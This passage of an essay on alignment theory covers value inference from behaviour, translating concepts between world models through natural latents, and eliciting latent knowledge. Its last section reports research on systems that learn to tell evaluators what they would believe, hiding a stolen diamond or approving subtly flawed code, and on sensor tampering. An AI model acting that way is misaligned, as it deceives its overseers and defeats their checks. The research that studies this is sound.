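| She wants the opposite of what she does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | lowest reward | bin if she is rested, open if tired |
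| She wants her post opened | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | highest if rested, lowest if tired | always open |
| She wants her post binned | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | lowest if rested, highest if tired | always bin |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the top three pairs of planner and reward degenerate: an indifferent planner with zero reward, a greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does, and an anti-greedy planner with that reward negated. Suppose a woman opens her post except when she is tired, when she bins it. Her behaviour fits equally well whether she wants the post opened and slips when she is tired, or wants it binned and manages this only when she is tired. Most people would choose the first explanation.

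This much ignorance is costly. The regret of a policy is the reward it gives up,

Reg(π, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*^π(*R*),

where *V*\*(*R*) is the most that any policy could expect to get and *V*^π(*R*) is what π would get. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound from Everitt and colleagues, which holds for every policy π that the robot might follow:

max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*).

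For a single letter, the largest possible regret is 2, which happens if one action is worth 1 and the robot takes the other, worth −1. A robot that always opens the letter risks the full 2. A robot that tosses a coin has an expected value of 0, so its expected regret is 1, exactly half the maximum, and no policy can guarantee less. This is a worst-case bound, so a robot with good reason to think some of the explanations are unlikely could expect to do much better.

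### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is a simplicity prior. Let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. For any compatible pair, applying *p* to *R* gives π, so *K*(*p*, *R*) cannot be much less than *K*(π). A few extra lines of code are enough to build each degenerate pair from π, so the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be.

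As an example with invented numbers, suppose the shortest description of the owner's whole policy takes 1,000,000 bits, applying a planner takes 50 bits of code, and building a degenerate pair takes 100. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,950 bits, and the degenerate ones take at most 1,000,100. If a sensible account of her biases and values takes 1,010,000 bits, a prior that halves with every extra bit makes each degenerate pair at least 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible account.

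Simplicity also cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative. Define the planner −*p* by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π,

so negating both parts leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. Negating twice restores the original pair, so the lengths of the two descriptions can differ only slightly in either direction. A difference of ten bits would still make one pair about a thousand times more probable than the other, but which pair gained would depend on details of the programming language and not on the owner.

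The compatibility theorem and the identity for negated pairs hold exactly. The results about length hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as negating a planner, add at most *c* bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if *c* seems small enough, but they have no formal test for that. Someone could design a language in which the digit 0 stands for the owner's true planner and reward, and every other pair needs an enormous program. Their claims about actual people and reasonable languages are therefore semi-formal.

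It is only a conjecture that a sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones. In its favour, they point out that a full account has to say how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and even with the order in which questions are asked, so any account contains information about whoever wrote it. Centuries of work on human rationality have also produced no simple method for separating values from mistakes. Even if the conjecture is false, the result about negation still means that simplicity cannot determine whether the owner wants her post opened or binned.

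Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward still allows at least one degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but using one of them in half the states and another in the rest could get around this requirement.

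Christiano's 2012 definition avoids the problem because it uses simplicity only to predict what the volunteer would do, then takes the volunteer's final number at face value. QACI relies on a hypothetical reply in the same way. People can check predictions of behaviour against what somebody actually does, but they can't check a division of behaviour into values and mistakes this way, because every pair of values and mistakes that fits the behaviour makes the same predictions.

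### Assumptions that people already share

People often judge that someone has acted against their own interests, and they often agree with each other about when this has happened. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observing behaviour. The two call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

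Two such assumptions are enough to identify what the owner wants done with her post. The first is that when she is rested, she takes the action she values more. This rules out the explanations that she wants nothing, wants the opposite of what she does, or wants her post binned. The second is that what she wants done with her post does not depend on how tired she is. This rules out the explanation that she wants exactly what she does, leaving only the explanation that she wants her post opened.

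Both assumptions can be stated exactly, so they could be part of a formal specification. But a friend of hers might reject the first. Perhaps she opens her post on good days out of duty, and admits that none of it matters to her only when she is exhausted. No further record of her evenings could show whether the assumption or the friend is right.

A wrong assumption can also be worse than none. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a mistaken model of someone's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. They want to find the smallest set of assumptions that lets data determine the rest. They cite one method as a promising start. It begins with a flexible model of a planner that is close to noisily rational, then adjusts the model to fit a person's systematic errors.

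Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject these methods' shared premise that human behaviour is well described as approximately maximising a utility or reward function. If they are right, there may be no true pair to find, and better assumptions would only produce a more convenient false one.

### Looking inside the person, or asking

The theorem concerns behaviour alone, so facts about a person's brain might distinguish between reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

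If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. Suppose one version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. If the variables mean what their names suggest, the first version is playing for money and the second for Bob's benefit. A brain has no variable names, so somebody has to decide which pattern of neurons represents the chance of winning. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI makes such decisions by adding criteria like coherence to the search for a decision algorithm. These criteria are also normative assumptions, though they apply to far richer evidence than behaviour alone.

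Asking Alice what she wants helps a great deal in practice, but her answer is also something she does, so a complete policy already includes it. If she says "I want the money", one compatible planner makes her report her wishes truthfully and another makes her hide them. We normally assume that people are truthful unless they have a reason not to be, and that they know their own minds fairly well. These assumptions are good for most purposes, but they are weakest where we most need help specifying an alignment target, such as when people are deceiving themselves or have never thought about the question.

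### PreDCA

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of agents, proposes inferring an agent's values from how unlikely random behaviour would be to satisfy them as well as the agent does. She first called her plan PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) and later renamed it computational superimitation. The AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing, identifies its user among them, works out the user's utility function and maximises it. It uses the utility function the user had before the AI started, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

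Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define the underlying measure of ability. Written for a utility function *U* and a person with policy π, it is

*g*(*U*) = −log₂ Pr[*U*(π′) ≥ *U*(π)],

where π′ is a policy drawn at random from some distribution ξ. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the person, *g* is 10. PreDCA combines this with a simplicity prior, so that

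Pr(*U*) ∝ 2^(*g*(*U*) − *K*(*U*)).

A utility function is probable if it is simple and the person is unusually good at satisfying it.

Suppose the owner is rested on 18 evenings and tired on 2, and behaves as before. A random policy opens the post with probability 1/2 each evening. *U* is the total reward over the 20 evenings, and the values of *K* are invented.

| What she wants | Random policies that do as well | *g* | *K* | *g* − *K* |
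|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Exactly what she does | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| The opposite of what she does | all | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| Her post opened | about 1 in 5,000 | 12.3 | 5 | 7.3 |
| Her post binned | nearly all | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The most probable explanation is that the owner wants her post opened, which is about five times as probable as the explanation that she wants exactly what she does. Zero utility gains nothing because every policy satisfies it equally. The negated rewards are improbable because they imply that she is very bad at getting what she wants. PreDCA thus distinguishes a reward from its negative by assuming that people are much better than chance at pursuing their goals. This normative assumption is plausible, but the owner's behaviour alone does not establish it.

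The result is sensitive to the numbers. If "when she is tired" were easy to express and brought the 15 bits down to 10, "she wants exactly what she does" would be more than six times as probable as "she wants her post opened". More evidence also favours the wrong explanation. With 180 rested evenings and 20 tired ones, and *K* as in the table, "exactly what she does" scores 185 and "her post opened" scores about 104. With coin-tossing policies, any regular mistake will be interpreted as a preference if the record is long enough.

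Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for ξ instead. A random draw then produces the owner's policy with probability roughly 2^(−*K*(π)), so a utility function that rewards exactly what she does has a *g* of at most about *K*(π). Describing that function also takes about *K*(π) bits, which cancels out the high *g*. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, therefore expects such contrived functions to fail the test in most cases.

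The change can also lower the scores of sensible goals. A commenter on Kosoy's article pointed out that a short program with unlimited time can pursue a goal extremely well by brute force. A simplicity prior gives that program a fairly high probability, so even brilliant behaviour may not look rare. Kosoy agreed, and regards the version without limits on computation as a toy model. A realistic version would count running time. Winning at Go, for example, would still be a simple goal, but a program that plays well and quickly is long, so good play would be rare again.

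### How much the inference could recover

Even with the right measure, several utility functions may fit an agent's behaviour. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour would determine its utility function up to harmless differences, but accepted in the same discussion that this is false as stated. Setting the agent's utility function to zero after some action the agent never takes leaves its behaviour optimal, so the behaviour doesn't reveal the change. She thinks a modified conjecture might hold. The counterexample matters because an AI may be able to do things that its user never does, and the user's behaviour doesn't show how the user would value those things.

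Learning from people can also conflict with improving on them. Kosoy expects the inference to become exact only as the person approaches perfect skill, when the AI could no longer do better than them. With a less skilled person, errors in the inferred values might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. She hopes to solve this by giving the AI more computing power than the person, so that it can pursue roughly the same goals with better plans.

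The measure also requires a boundary between the person and the world. A person's inputs could be the light on their retinas or the signals entering their cortex, and their outputs could be muscle movements or inner speech. Even a thermostat's boundary and goal depend on how one describes it. Kosoy wants to make this choice with a mathematical agent detector, using a theory of which programs the universe is running. The theory originally implied that nothing could be worse than the destruction of everything, which does not match people's preferences. She has since reported a seemingly satisfactory solution.

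Kosoy answers the objection that people have no utility functions by arguing that anyone who asks whether an AI is good or safe is already treating people as having fairly well-defined values. She compares these values to the Sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun. The analogy only partly holds, because different ways of drawing the Sun's edge move its centre very little, while different ways of dividing the owner's behaviour into values and mistakes can lead to opposite conclusions about what the owner wants.

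### What would settle the matter

Experiments will not overturn the compatibility theorem, but they could help settle the open question of whether a modest set of normative assumptions gives stable answers. Researchers could build artificial agents with known rewards and systematic biases, then check whether a method recovers the rewards without information about the biases. Failure would be strong evidence against the method, but success would be weaker evidence for it, because the designers would have specified what counted as a bias in the agents, and no such specification exists for people.

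PreDCA would benefit from a proof that the behaviour of agents with limited computing power determines their utility functions closely enough to rank the actions an AI might take. Kosoy also wants to connect the theory to cognitive science and study scaled-down systems before anyone relies on it.

For people, the best available test is whether different sources of evidence agree. Researchers could infer the values of a robot's owner separately from her behaviour, her brain and her considered statements, then vary their assumptions within the range reasonable people accept. If nearly every combination of evidence and assumptions indicated that she wants her tax documents kept, the robot could keep them without anyone deciding which combination was correct. If the conclusion about the rest of her post changed with each assumption, more data about her evenings would not help, and whoever wrote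 the specification would have to choose an assumption and defend it.

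## Whether a definition can refer to the same things in another model of the world

Even if every method led to the conclusion that the robot's owner wants her tax documents kept, the robot would have to find "tax documents" in its own model of the world. That model might track the shapes, weights and surface patterns of objects and contain nothing that matches her category. "Wellbeing" and "consent" would be even harder to find. The same problem arises for the safety specifications of Dalrymple and colleagues when developers learn the world model from data, because a rule against making papers unreadable does not specify which learned quantity represents a paper. QACI only requires locating strings of bits in a universe, and relies on a hypothetical person's reply for the rest.

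### Values depend on things people infer

The mind infers objects such as friends and trees to explain the light that reaches the eyes, rather than observing them directly. These objects are therefore latent variables in a person's model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are mostly a function of such variables.

People also care about the true values of the variables, not only their own estimates. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out. They may also care about the happiness of strangers they will never affect, so none of their choices reveals that they care.

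Wentworth shows what can go wrong when an AI satisfies people's estimates instead. The AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide, so the AI learns that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions would not solve the problem, because people cannot foresee all the effects of an action. Some actions may not even fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern thinker's model.

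The AI should therefore aim at the things themselves, but people's concepts of those things belong to models that may be wrong. If the AI adopts a person's model, it will make the same bad predictions. If it uses a better model, that model may lack the variables the person cares about. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds to a variable, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy.

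### Goals that lose their terms

A single agent can have the same problem when it changes its theory of physics. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can now predict the world better, but its goal no longer assigns a value to any state described in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an "ontology" is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world.

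A goal that concerned only the agent's sensor readings would still apply after the agent changed its model of the world. De Blanc rejects this solution because the readings are a proxy for the outside world, and the agent could tamper with them, for example by warming the thermometer instead of the room.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal. Let *U* be a utility function on the states of the old model. A function φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of *U* over that distribution. To find φ, a program also looks for a function in the other direction and adjusts both until each model simulates the other as accurately as possible.

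De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five squares. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the program. It also includes a second goal, to which the same φ applies.

| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
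|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal is one step from the right end | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The method preserves the first goal. Under the second, the agent gets half credit for standing in the middle of the corridor, two steps from the end, and whoever set the goal might not agree with that. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it would need too much computation for large ones.

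### Models that agree on every observation

De Blanc's agent changes its model because the new one predicts better, but translation can also fail between models that predict equally well. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that two theories can predict all the same observations and still have entirely different internal parts.

Suppose the household robot records each day whether its owner slept well and whether she was cheerful. She sleeps well on half of all days and is cheerful on half, and the two records match on 75% of days. At least three models fit these records.

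| Model | How it explains the match | Includes wellbeing? |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep first | Her mood follows her sleep with probability 75% | No |
| Mood first | Her sleep follows her mood with probability 75% | No |
| Hidden cause | Her wellbeing is good or poor, and her sleep and mood each match it with probability 85.4% | Yes |

The third model gives the same predictions as the others because both records match her wellbeing, or both fail to, with probability 0.854² + 0.146² ≈ 0.75. If the owner thinks in terms of the third model and wants her wellbeing to be good, a robot that uses the first model has no wellbeing variable to improve. The robot could buy her a better mattress and see whether her mood improved. This might rule out one of the models, but several others could fit the new results.

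Depression may be a real case of this kind. In a 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski notes that people talk about depression as a single underlying condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI that modelled only the symptoms would have to help people get rid of something its model did not contain. It would fail them if it only convinced them that their depression was gone.

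### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when someone can be certain that another model contains a particular variable, whatever else that model contains. Suppose a person and an AI assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ can have two useful properties.

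*Mediation* means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).

Λ then accounts for everything that connects the two parts.

*Redundancy* means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the colour.

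A natural latent has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. In the idealised case, if two regions of the gas are some distance apart, the molecules in either one are enough to determine the temperature, so it is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the exact motion of the molecules in one region gives no further information about the other, so the temperature also mediates. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell's account of their research programme, explains that collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty about their motion until only a few quantities, such as the total energy, still help either a human or a superintelligence to predict the gas.

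The first theorem states that if Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, *X*₁ and *X*₂ both contain the information in Λ′, and Λ accounts for everything they have in common, so Λ must contain that information too. The exact case has a short proof. Given Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are also independent. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

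The second theorem concerns translation between a person's latent and an AI's when both mediate between *X*₁ and *X*₂. The person's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whichever mediating latent the AI uses, exactly when the person's latent is natural. One direction follows from the first theorem. For the other, Wentworth and Lorell point out that the AI could use *X*₁ itself as its latent, since *X*₁ trivially accounts for its own connection to *X*₂, or it could use *X*₂. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, the person's latent must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

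This would help de Blanc's agent. If its old and new theories make the same predictions about two regions of the gas, and the new theory accounts for the connection between those regions, then the new theory must contain the temperature in some form, whether or not it includes atoms.

### Two batches of coin flips

Variables rarely have these properties exactly outside idealised examples, so the theorems allow for errors. The errors are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip.

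In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates between them with no error.

The majority side is only approximately redundant, because the second batch might have a different majority from the first. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Nearly all of this comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so for about 6% of possible coins, either side is roughly equally likely to be the majority. That is about one bit of uncertainty for 6% of coins, or an average of about 0.06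 bits across all coins.

According to the first theorem, the bias determines the majority to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. A more careful proof lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

The same reasoning applies to models that look nothing like Carol's. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a case in which one agent explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while another predicts them equally well with a large, messy neural network. If a researcher finds activity in the network that mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, that activity must approximately encode the die's bias, even though nobody designed the network to represent a die.

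### What the guarantee requires

The theorems tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that the two agents make identical predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, though the agents can disagree about the rest of the world. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), which concerns an earlier version of the theory, warns that the guarantee can fail when the predictions agree only approximately. But people want an AI doctor because it will predict their health better than they can, so its predictions may differ from theirs just where the translation of "health" matters.

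The agents must also divide their observations into *X*₁ and *X*₂ in the same way. This is easy for two regions of gas. For consent, one agent might separate what people say beforehand from how they feel afterwards, while another might separate what people know from what they agree to. The two divisions could have different natural latents, or none.

Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires *X*₁ and *X*₂ to be independent given some quantity that can be worked out from either of them. The owner's sleep and mood do not meet this condition, because only a constant can be worked out from either record without error, and a constant does not explain why the records match on 75% of days. Her wellbeing, in the hidden-cause model, does explain it, but someone who knows only how she slept still has about 0.60 bits of uncertainty about her wellbeing. The theorem's bound is twice that,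 1.2 bits, which is more than the one bit of uncertainty they started with, so the theorem does not guarantee that another model contains her wellbeing.

A longer record could change this. Suppose her wellbeing stays the same for 31 days, and each day's sleep and mood still match it independently with probability 85.4%. Whether she slept well on most nights, or was in a good mood on most days, would then reveal her wellbeing with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of error. Wellbeing would be an excellent natural latent between the two records, and any model that made the same predictions and accounted for the connection between the records would have to contain it. This depends on the example's assumption that only wellbeing connects sleep and mood. If a bad night also worsened the next day's mood directly, wellbeing would no longer explain all of the connection between the records.

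Nobody has shown that wellbeing or consent, as people understand them, are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that Wentworth and Lorell keep using examples such as gases and dogs and very rarely discuss friendship or goodness. Commenters on that post doubted even some simpler cases. Chairs vary greatly in physical form, and may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Honesty is a harder case. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home as food, but few people would call its owner dishonest, perhaps because they don't regard ants as creatures they communicate with. The commenter who gave this example worried that a superintelligence might see humans the same way. Another commenter argued that calling something dishonest partly expresses disapproval. If so, the concept depends on the values of whoever uses it, and a mind with different values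 might have no equivalent.

Wentworth and Lorell do not claim to have covered such concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that everyday concepts will be more complicated structures that combine several natural latents. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the theory helps identify which variables belong in a high-level description of a system, but reveals little about how to represent them or what laws connect them.

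The theorems guarantee that a translation exists, but it may be hard to find because they do not identify the function or ensure that it is simple. For example, the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas determine its temperature, but calculating the temperature from them requires knowing the formula. Getting an AI to report what its internal variables imply is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the next section discusses.

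### Evidence that different minds share concepts

In practice, people and machines seem to share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, from which Wentworth and Lorell infer that babies have already picked out the likely meanings before they hear the word. Researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and have had success merging separately trained networks. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different modern networks are converging on a common representation of reality, an idea they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

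*An Ontology of Representations* (2026) accepts that networks converge but attributes this to similar training data, which people collected with human instruments and sorted into human categories. Adding satellite images and medical scans to the photographs makes the data more varied, but these also come from human instruments and categories. The best evidence for convergence also concerns simple visual features such as edge detectors. These are close to the mathematically best way to encode an image, so it is unsurprising that networks share them. There is much less evidence of convergence on concepts like "dog". Researchers may also pay more attention to tidy features than to untidy ones, such as neurons that respond to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

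If a current language model shares people's concept of consent only because it learned from their writing, developers can still use that concept to align it. The dependence on human writing becomes a problem in situations that people have not written about, or with an AI that learns mostly from its own experience. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026) adds that natural latents belong to a particular environment, and that a language model's environment has mostly been text. A variable that explains how people write about consent may differ from the one that explains whether they consent.

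A commenter on *An Ontology of Representations* reported results that support both sides. A network that could memorise its training text reached 97% accuracy on it but learned nothing that transferred to new material. The same kind of network, trained on more text than it could memorise, reached only 42.75% but could sort novels it had never seen into coherent groups. The method also worked on gene-expression data, where it raised a standard measure of accuracy from 0.534 to 0.902 (0.5 is chance). Shared human writing would not easily explain this improvement. The results also suggest that networks learn general concepts only when they cannot memorise their training data.

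The essay's objections to the gas example are less persuasive as objections to the theorems. It points out that temperature is the average energy of motion in an ideal gas but something quite different in a gas of photons. This doesn't matter for translation, because the theorems apply to two parts of one system and don't require temperature to have the same physical basis everywhere. The objection that physicists have to choose how finely to divide a system's possible states is more relevant, since two agents might choose differently. The essay disputes the further claim that the concepts people care about will generally meet the theorems' conditions, not the mathematics.

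Developers who find a concept in a network may still be unable to use it as a goal. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that break a network's activity into separate features. Features usually responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many of them, and changing one feature often affected several concepts. A developer who found features for consent might therefore be unable to make a goal depend on consent alone.

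### From one variable to many

A natural latent is a single variable, but a person's model of the world has many variables that depend on one another. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with this by attaching each latent variable to the group of observations that it helps explain. In a picture of a tree, for example, one variable could describe the tree's position and affect the whole picture, while others describe single branches. A model scores well under the theory if each group of observations requires little information beyond what is needed to describe that group.

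If two models both have perfect scores, each variable in one is a function of the matching variable in the other and the broader variables above it. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the corresponding result for natural latents is a special case. But Demski notes in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) that both theories assume the agents agree on some observations, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and try to derive shared abstract concepts from that agreement.

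Eisenstat's *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) says the theory still needs conditions loose enough to cover interesting cases but strict enough to make the variables nearly unique. Eisenstat also wants less artificial examples than the current one, which involves sums of dice rolls. In some cases, a variable in one model matches a small set of variables in the other, not just one. That could be enough to specify a target, since "friend" could refer to a known combination of three of the robot's variables.

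Other conditions might also work. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) shows that hidden concepts can be identified from data if the classes in the data are diverse enough. If only some of the classes are diverse enough, the method can still give guarantees for some of the concepts.

### When nothing corresponds

Demski doubts that an AI should always look for the best available translation, because even the best one may be bad. He imagines people who believe they should be honest, work hard and not murder because this keeps their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep these values and drop the explanation. They might instead abandon everything they had justified by ghosts and keep only things like pleasure and beauty. Or they might try to work out which values they would have held anyway. Comparing their model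 with a better one does not show which response is right. They might also distrust their first reaction and want to think it over, which leads back to the question of which kind of idealised reflection to use.

Demski suggests using people's own standards to judge whether one model is better than another. A patient might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression to judge how depressed she was more accurately than she could. Similarly, an AI could use any model that, by people's standards, tracks the things they care about. It should not aim to match their estimates, because it could do that by fooling them.

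This proposal covers far more concepts than the theorems, but it is much less precise. Demski doesn't define those standards formally, and people may apply them differently. For example, the robot's owner might accept a month of sleep and mood records as a better guide to her wellbeing than her own impression, or she might feel miserable despite what the records show and conclude that the robot was measuring something else.

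## Whether correct feedback settles what a system does outside training

Even if the household robot shares all its owner's concepts and has received only accurate ratings, it may still learn a goal she did not intend. If she has noticed every lost paper so far, the robot would have received the same ratings whether its goal was "keep her papers safe" or "make her think her papers are safe". The two goals lead to different behavior only when the robot can lose a paper without her finding out.

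*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem for a system that answers questions. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A trained predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some forecasts look good because the diamond stays safe, and others because a thief has tampered with the camera. The predictor could hardly forecast the faked picture without representing the tampering somehow. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means training a system to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot observe.

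Developers could attach a "reporter" to the predictor and train it on scenes that people can label with confidence. The reporter might become a direct translator, which puts into words what the predictor's model contains about the diamond. It might instead become a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers on every labelled scene, so they get the same training score. If a thief takes the diamond and undetectably tampers with the camera, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

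### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which show how facts in the world, an agent's decision and its score depend on one another. One diagram describes the real environment and another the agent's model of it. Both contain the same variables, so the results do not depend on a mismatch between human and machine concepts.

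Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable *Y*. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if the agent's model makes *y* the most probable value, so that

*P*ᴬ(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ *P*ᴬ(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*,

where *P*ᴬ is probability according to the agent's model and *o* is everything the agent observes.

For example, a football referee may rely on linesmen who judge offside correctly 99% of the time. When they make a mistake and he repeats it, his call is honest but not truthful, because he lacks the information to do better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they took bribes, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest but not truthful, because his model of the world is wrong.

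Theorem 4.1 covers agents with neither problem. If an agent's observations are enough to identify *Y*, then above some level of capability its best guess about *Y* is always correct, and its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's result that an agent must have a nearly accurate causal model if it performs almost optimally under every change to its environment. Friedl and colleagues show that the error in the agent's probability for *Y* is at most proportional to its regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best policy's. If the error were at most ten times the regret, for instance, any regret below 0.05 would leave the true value with a probability above 50%. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the answer affects the agent's score directly, without first changing the world, so it doesn't cover cases like a published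 forecast that could start a bank run.

Developers usually cannot read a system's beliefs, but they can reward true answers. An agent that seeks this reward does best by giving its honest best guess, even if some of its guesses are wrong.

### Two systems with the same perfect record

Developers can reward true answers only when they know the truth, so the rewards may also fit other goals. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. The desk example was ambiguous in this way because the owner had rated only jobs on which reward functions A and B agreed. Such ambiguity makes goal misgeneralisation possible, because an agent can be optimal in training and still perform very badly on the original goal elsewhere.

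Their main example is a system that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels all the training code correctly. The system then receives code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The table compares a capable honest system with an evaluation simulator, Friedl and colleagues' term for a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe.

| Code | Is it correct? | Engineer's label | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
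|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: adds two numbers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Training: crashes on an empty list | no | no | no | no |
| Training: skips the last item in a list | no | no | no | no |
| New: contains a flaw the engineer can't find | no | none, but would be yes | no | yes |

Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators who make mistakes that a system can learn to predict. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 programs, and the engineer wrongly approves all 20 that contain a certain timing error. An honest system that recognises the error matches 980 of the engineer's labels, while the evaluation simulator matches all 1,000. Any agent that achieves the best possible training score must therefore be dishonest about those 20 programs, and more data labelled in the same way would strengthen the incentive. If the engineer instead mislabelled 20 programs at random, there would be no such incentive,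 because nobody could predict which labels were wrong and the truth would remain the best guess about each one.

Correcting the 20 labels gives both systems a perfect record. Theorem 5.2 shows that training may still produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and if training does not distinguish between agents that are equally capable on the training situations. The proof compares a goal that rewards the most probable truth with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The two goals reward the same answers throughout training and different answers wherever the evaluator would be wrong.

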